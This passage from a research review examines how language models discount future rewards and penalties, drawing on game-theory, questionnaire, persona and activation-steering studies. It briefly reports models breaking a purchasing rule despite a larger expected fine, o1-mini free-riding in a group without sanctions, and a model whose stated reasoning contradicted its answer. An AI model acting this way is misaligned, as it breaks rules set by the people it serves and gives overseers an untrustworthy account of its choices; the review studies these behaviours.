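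All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may make the connection without help. The study also tested only a one-round delay. If complaints took three rounds to lower the rating, a note attributing the drop to the most recent change would often be wrong.

### Punishment by other players

Economists study punishment with *public-goods games*. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which pays out equally to everyone. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens. In many experiments, people contribute less as the game goes on, unless they can pay to punish those who hold back.

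In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four players each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and each token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player. In a second stage, a player could spend one token to take three away from another player. This option raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens.

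At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, so contributing less was a sensible response. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people usually do, but contributions still didn't rise. The program that read the models' replies recorded a zero for every punishment it couldn't interpret, which may have weakened the threat. The study is a single-author working draft on small, older models, so it's weak evidence about current ones.

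Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose in each round between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without either. People who play this game move to the first group and hand out 1.66 punishments for every reward. All nine models and settings tested rewarded more than they punished, with between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward. Llama 3.3 70B still contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people. Its cooperation can't have depended much on actual punishment, because it handed out only 0.06 punishments per reward.

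OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time. It contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. In one explanation, it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because nothing in that group enforced cooperation. The possibility of punishment can't deter a player who is free to join a group without it. These results are from early 2025, and OpenAI has long since released successors to the o1 models.

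### Games with and without a known end

Teo also varied how long the game would last, which comes closer to testing patience than anything in the purchasing or marketplace studies. One version had ten rounds. In the other, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which corresponds to γ = 0.8 if the discount factor is interpreted as the probability that the game continues.

The condition for a trigger strategy, which the pricing algorithms made familiar, applies here too. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens per round. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute earns 44 once. If everybody then stops contributing, each earns 20 from the next round on. Contributing is worthwhile if

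γ ≥ (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5

At γ = 0.8, the threat of losing the others' contributions is therefore enough to sustain cooperation. The threat is not enough if the game lasts exactly ten rounds, at least among players who care only about their own tokens. Nobody can retaliate after the tenth round, so these players have no reason to contribute in it. That removes the reason to contribute in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

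The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, which Teo did not train further, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game, as the theory predicts. The number of rounds alone doesn't explain the difference, because the open-ended game lasts only five rounds on average. The smaller models' contributions did not differ between the two versions.

But when the prompt announced the final round, the large model kept contributing its usual amount at every randomness setting but one, instead of working backwards from the end. People usually contribute somewhat less in the last round. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation, without calculating what later rounds were worth. Teo also cites F. M. Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which cooperation collapsed in the last round of games with a known end.

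## What language models say about waiting

Teo's games measure a model's patience only indirectly, by how much it contributes when later rounds matter. Most researchers instead offer a language model the same choices between money now and more money later that psychologists offer people, and calculate a discount rate from the answers. Models often look more patient than people in these tests, but the same model can look patient in one test and very impatient in another.

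### From single choices to a discount curve

Suppose a model takes $1,000 now over $1,100 in a year, waits if the later amount is $1,300, and is equally likely to choose either option at $1,200. Its *indifference point* for a one-year delay is $1,200, so a dollar a year away counts as about 83 cents now (1,000 / 1,200). Researchers repeat this for other delays and fit a curve through the resulting points.

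In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. They estimated an indifference point for each delay, then checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve fit the points better.

If the model in the example chooses to wait five years only for $2,000 or more, a hyperbolic curve with k = 1/60 per month fits both that amount and the $1,200 for one year exactly. An exponential curve fitted to the five-year amount gives $1,149 for one year, which is $51 too low.

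GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size, while the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't show this. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward five years away keeps half its value if k = 1/60 per month, but less than 2% if k = 1 per month.

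The trend describes only models with a consistent discount curve, because the researchers left the others out of their main analysis. Every choice also included an immediate payment, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o's choices would change as a payment came closer. Hyperbolic discounting matters for compliance because of such changes.

### Implied interest rates

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, had models choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. They tested 240 combinations of amount and delay, 20 times each, and reversed the order of the options half the time. For each model, they then found the annual interest rate, from 0% to 20%, that best matched its 4,800 answers. A chooser with a rate of 5% takes $100 now over $105 in a year but waits for $106.

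The 16 models came out between May 2024 and November 2025. These are the rates for four families:

| Family | Implied annual interest rate, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 11.4% (3.5), 6.9% (4), 6.8% (4.5) |
| Claude Opus | 7.5% (4.1), 5.3% (4.5) |
| Gemini Pro | 7.4% (1.5), 5.4% (2.5), 11.3% (3, preview) |
| GPT | 6.7% (4o), 4.1% (4.1), 4.9% (5) |

Newer models were more consistent, though not always more patient. Fish and colleagues scored consistency by comparing each model's answers with those of a chooser who applies one discount rate throughout, with 1 meaning no gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than most, partly because it was especially impatient about one-month delays. The researchers note that this impatience would make sense if the model assumed that waiting causes the user some trouble, which a few extra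 dollars wouldn't cover.

In another test, the prompt included an interest rate for the model to use. The 15 models given this test chose correctly at least 94% of the time, even though the researchers picked amounts close to the indifference point. A company that wants its assistant to discount at a certain rate may therefore get good results by stating the rate in the prompt, at least for simple choices like these.

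### The same questions that people answer

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave four models Kirby's 27-question survey. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, a Gemini model and a Claude model each had a rate of 0.0016. People who didn't use drugs averaged 0.013 in Kirby's study, which is five to eight times the models' rates.

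At a discount rate of k = 0.013, $100 in 180 days is worth 100/(1 + 0.013 × 180), or about $30 now. At k = 0.0016, it is worth about $78.

These models look more patient than people in a survey, but less patient than the models in *EconEvals*. Valuing $100 in 180 days at $78 implies an interest rate of about 51% a year. At Claude 4.5 Opus's rate of 5.3%, the same payment would be worth $97. Even the least generous of Kirby's questions offers about 6% a year for waiting, so someone with a rate of 5.3% should always choose the later payment. The Claude model in the survey evidently did not. It may have been a different version, and *EconEvals* asked the model to choose on a user's behalf and explain its reasoning, but the gap is too large to treat either figure as a fixed property of Claude.

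Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found a large gap between two tests of the same models. In the second test, they kept the immediate amount and the delay from each of the 27 questions and varied the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's answer changed. This gave a separate k for every question on which they found such a point:

| | k per day | Present value of $100 in 180 days |
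|---|---|---|
| People who didn't use drugs, survey | 0.013 | $30 |
| Qwen3-4B, survey | 0.0025 | $69 |
| Qwen3-4B, varying the later amount (median) | 0.018 | $24 |
| Qwen3-8B, survey | 0.0016 | $78 |
| Qwen3-8B, varying the later amount (median) | 0.057 | $9 |

On the second test, both models were less patient than people in the survey. The result for Qwen3-8B is weaker, because its answer changed on only eight of the 27 questions. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on 26, but its k values varied widely, with a mean of 0.076 and a maximum of 0.657. The finding that models are more patient than people therefore depends on the test.

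The results were still inconclusive when the models were asked to reason before answering. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose the immediate payment on most questions, whatever the later amount. Its explanation for choosing $31 today over $85 in a week mentioned inflation. It also chose $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a discount rate k above 2.7 per day, about 200 times the human average.

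Sometimes a model's reasoning didn't match its answer. When Qwen3-4B played a heroin user choosing between $14 today and $280 in 19 days, it wrote that it would prefer the $14 but then answered "later".

### Choices that fit no discount rate

A discount rate summarises a model's choices only if longer delays make it less willing to wait. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The larger payments went up to $85 and the delays up to 180 days. In some choices, both payments were in the future.

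They modelled the chance that a model picks the later payment as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d·d + b_r·r)

where d is the extra delay, r is the extra money as a fraction of the earlier payment, and σ converts any number into a probability. For an orderly discounter, b_d is negative and b_r positive. The premium that makes the two options equally likely, −(b₀ + b_d·d)/b_r, then rises with the delay.

For most of the models, the fitted pattern wasn't orderly. Qwen3-4B required less extra money to accept a longer delay than a shorter one. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. The extra money it required rose with the length of the delay, although it hardly discounted short delays. The amount also changed when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

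*Sparks of Rationality* and *Utility Engineering* conflict less than they seem to, because *Utility Engineering* excluded models without a consistent discount curve, while *Sparks of Rationality* reported them. The models in *EconEvals* were also mostly much larger than the Qwen3 models, and *EconEvals* found that newer models tended to be more consistent. Orderly discounting may therefore be common in leading models and unreliable in small ones. But the studies also used different amounts, delays and prompts, so size may not fully explain the difference.

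### Changing the answer with a prompt

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people, the opposite of the 2026 survey result. GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier payment regardless of the amounts. Both models were more patient when asked in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often describe the future without a separate future tense. Some earlier research reports a similar link between language and patience in people.

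*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twelve models would become more or less patient when told to. The models saw a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and picked the first one at which they would switch to waiting. One prompt told them to be future-oriented and another told them to be present-oriented.

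The implied discount factors could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference between the two prompts was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. GPT-4o's answers became less patient when the prompt told it to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers to the same question were scattered.

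The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. Telling them that they lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no difference. Mazyaki and colleagues attribute the two models' success to their training in reasoning. That is plausible, but two models are a small sample, and the stakes were so small that even a patient person might not bother to wait for an extra cent.

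Personas had mixed effects in the survey by Rios-Sialer and colleagues. Telling the Qwen3 models to answer as a heroin user raised k about 1.6-fold. That is close to the nearly twofold difference between the human groups, but one or two changed answers could produce the whole effect, because adjacent questions in the survey differ by a factor of about 1.3 on average. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the persona made it choose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions. Its stated reason was that waiting might help with its recovery. In the second test, it even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once.

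Fish and colleagues repeated the test with six models, giving the user 36 different names. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in interest rates, and the names had no significant overall effect. Irrelevant details may therefore have little effect on leading models, although changing the role, question format or reasoning instructions can have a large effect, at least on smaller models.

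### Changing the answer from inside

Researchers can also alter a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the activations that determine whether Qwen3-4B picks a short-term or long-term option. In one method, they ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied some activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. This and three other methods pointed to the middle and later layers of the network, especially the part of layer 24 that combines information from different words.

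At the end of the user's message, the model's activations already encoded the time horizon but not the choice. The choice became clear over the next few tokens, which are the formatting markers between the user's turn and the model's. This model answers without a separate reasoning stage, so its preference is largely settled before the first word of its reply.

The researchers then *steered* the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it wrote. They derived the pattern from the difference between short-term and long-term answers. At the best setting, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Steering in the opposite direction favoured short-term answers and shifted the model's longer replies from strategic planning to immediate problems. Stronger steering made the text worse.

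Reading a preference from the activations was easier than changing it. A simple classifier told short-term from long-term text with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26, but steering at that layer had little effect, and steering worked best four to seven layers earlier. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe their evidence for steering as suggestive.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to financial advice. A user asks whether to take one amount of money now or another later. The test combines eight ratios of later to immediate money, twelve delays and eight overall sizes, for 768 answers per setting. The pattern came from short-term and long-term answers unrelated to this task, and the paper presents the result as evidence that steering carries over to new kinds of question. If so, a developer could make a model recommend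 waiting more often without retraining it, though the model's actions might not change in the same way.

### Why a patient answer may not mean compliance

In these tests, the later outcome is always a gain of money, whereas a fine is a loss. People discount losses less steeply than gains, but models may not, so we can't infer a model's k for fines from its k for rewards.

The model also never gets the money it chooses. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30. It spent several paragraphs considering whether the right answer was "indifferent", since an AI can't receive money, and then chose the $30. An answer reached this way reflects the model's guess about the purpose of the question as much as any preference.

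*EconEvals* has models choose on a user's behalf, which is closer to what a purchasing assistant does. At an interest rate of 5.3%, delaying a fine by a year would hardly weaken it. But some models in Okamoto and colleagues' study broke the purchasing rule even when the expected fine was well above the saving and the prompt mentioned no delay, and patience about money wouldn't correct that.

The interest rates may also reflect textbook knowledge. Most of the rates in *EconEvals* are between 4% and 7%, a common range in writing about savings and investments. A model trained on thousands of worked examples could apply a familiar rate to a question that resembles them, but not give later consequences the same weight in a task that doesn't look like a finance problem. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations, and Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates hold in other contexts.

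Finally, the questions state the amount and the date, and usually present the payment as certain. An agent doing a task has to notice that a penalty is possible, estimate its probability and connect it with what it is about to do. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace mostly failed to make that connection until a note stated it. A model with a very low k can still fail at any of these steps.

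### From answers to long tasks

Rios-Sialer and colleagues moved from testing preferences towards testing planning, using 960 investment questions. The model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and some prompts set a deadline. With a deadline one to five years away, only the smaller investment can pay out in time, so the model could choose it regardless of how patient it is.

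About half the time, Qwen3-4B chose the investment that would miss the deadline. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options, and raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 had almost no effect. But with no deadline, its preference stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order. A consistent answer about waiting therefore didn't mean the model could use a time limit correctly. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including o3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

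*EconEvals* also contains tasks that last 100 rounds, in which models set prices, assign workers or buy equipment and learn from the results. Comparing models' performance on these tasks with their interest rates gives a rough idea of whether their stated patience matches their behavior. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest interest rates, at 11.3%, but did best at both pricing and purchasing. GPT-4.1 had one of the lowest, at 4.1%, and was among the three weakest at purchasing.

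Trying an unfamiliar purchasing plan is a little like waiting, because the result may be worse now but the information can help later. On the harder versions of the task, o4-mini tried a smaller share of new plans than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro, although its interest rate in the questionnaire, 3.9%, was the lowest of the four. A low questionnaire rate therefore isn't enough to predict far-sighted behaviour. Stated patience may still matter, since these tasks depend heavily on skill and involve few models.

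Bargaining may be a better place to look, since holding out for a better deal means giving something up. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yuan Deng and others in which two language models exchanged offers and appeared to have "some kind of internal discount factors". The analysis was preliminary and didn't involve penalties. Mazyaki and colleagues write about long-term assistance, but their evidence comes from the questions about 20 cents.

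A direct test would use a model's answers to predict how long a fine must be delayed before the model stops complying. A hyperbolic discounter gives up a gain b to avoid a guaranteed fine P as long as the fine arrives within (P/b − 1)/k days. With a fine ten times the gain, Qwen3-8B's k of 0.0016 from the survey predicts compliance for delays of up to 5,625 days, or about 15 years, while its k of 0.057 from the second test predicts compliance for only 158 days. Varying the fine's due date in the purchasing test would show whether either prediction holds. If the model broke the rule even with the fine due next week, neither measure of k would explain its behaviour.
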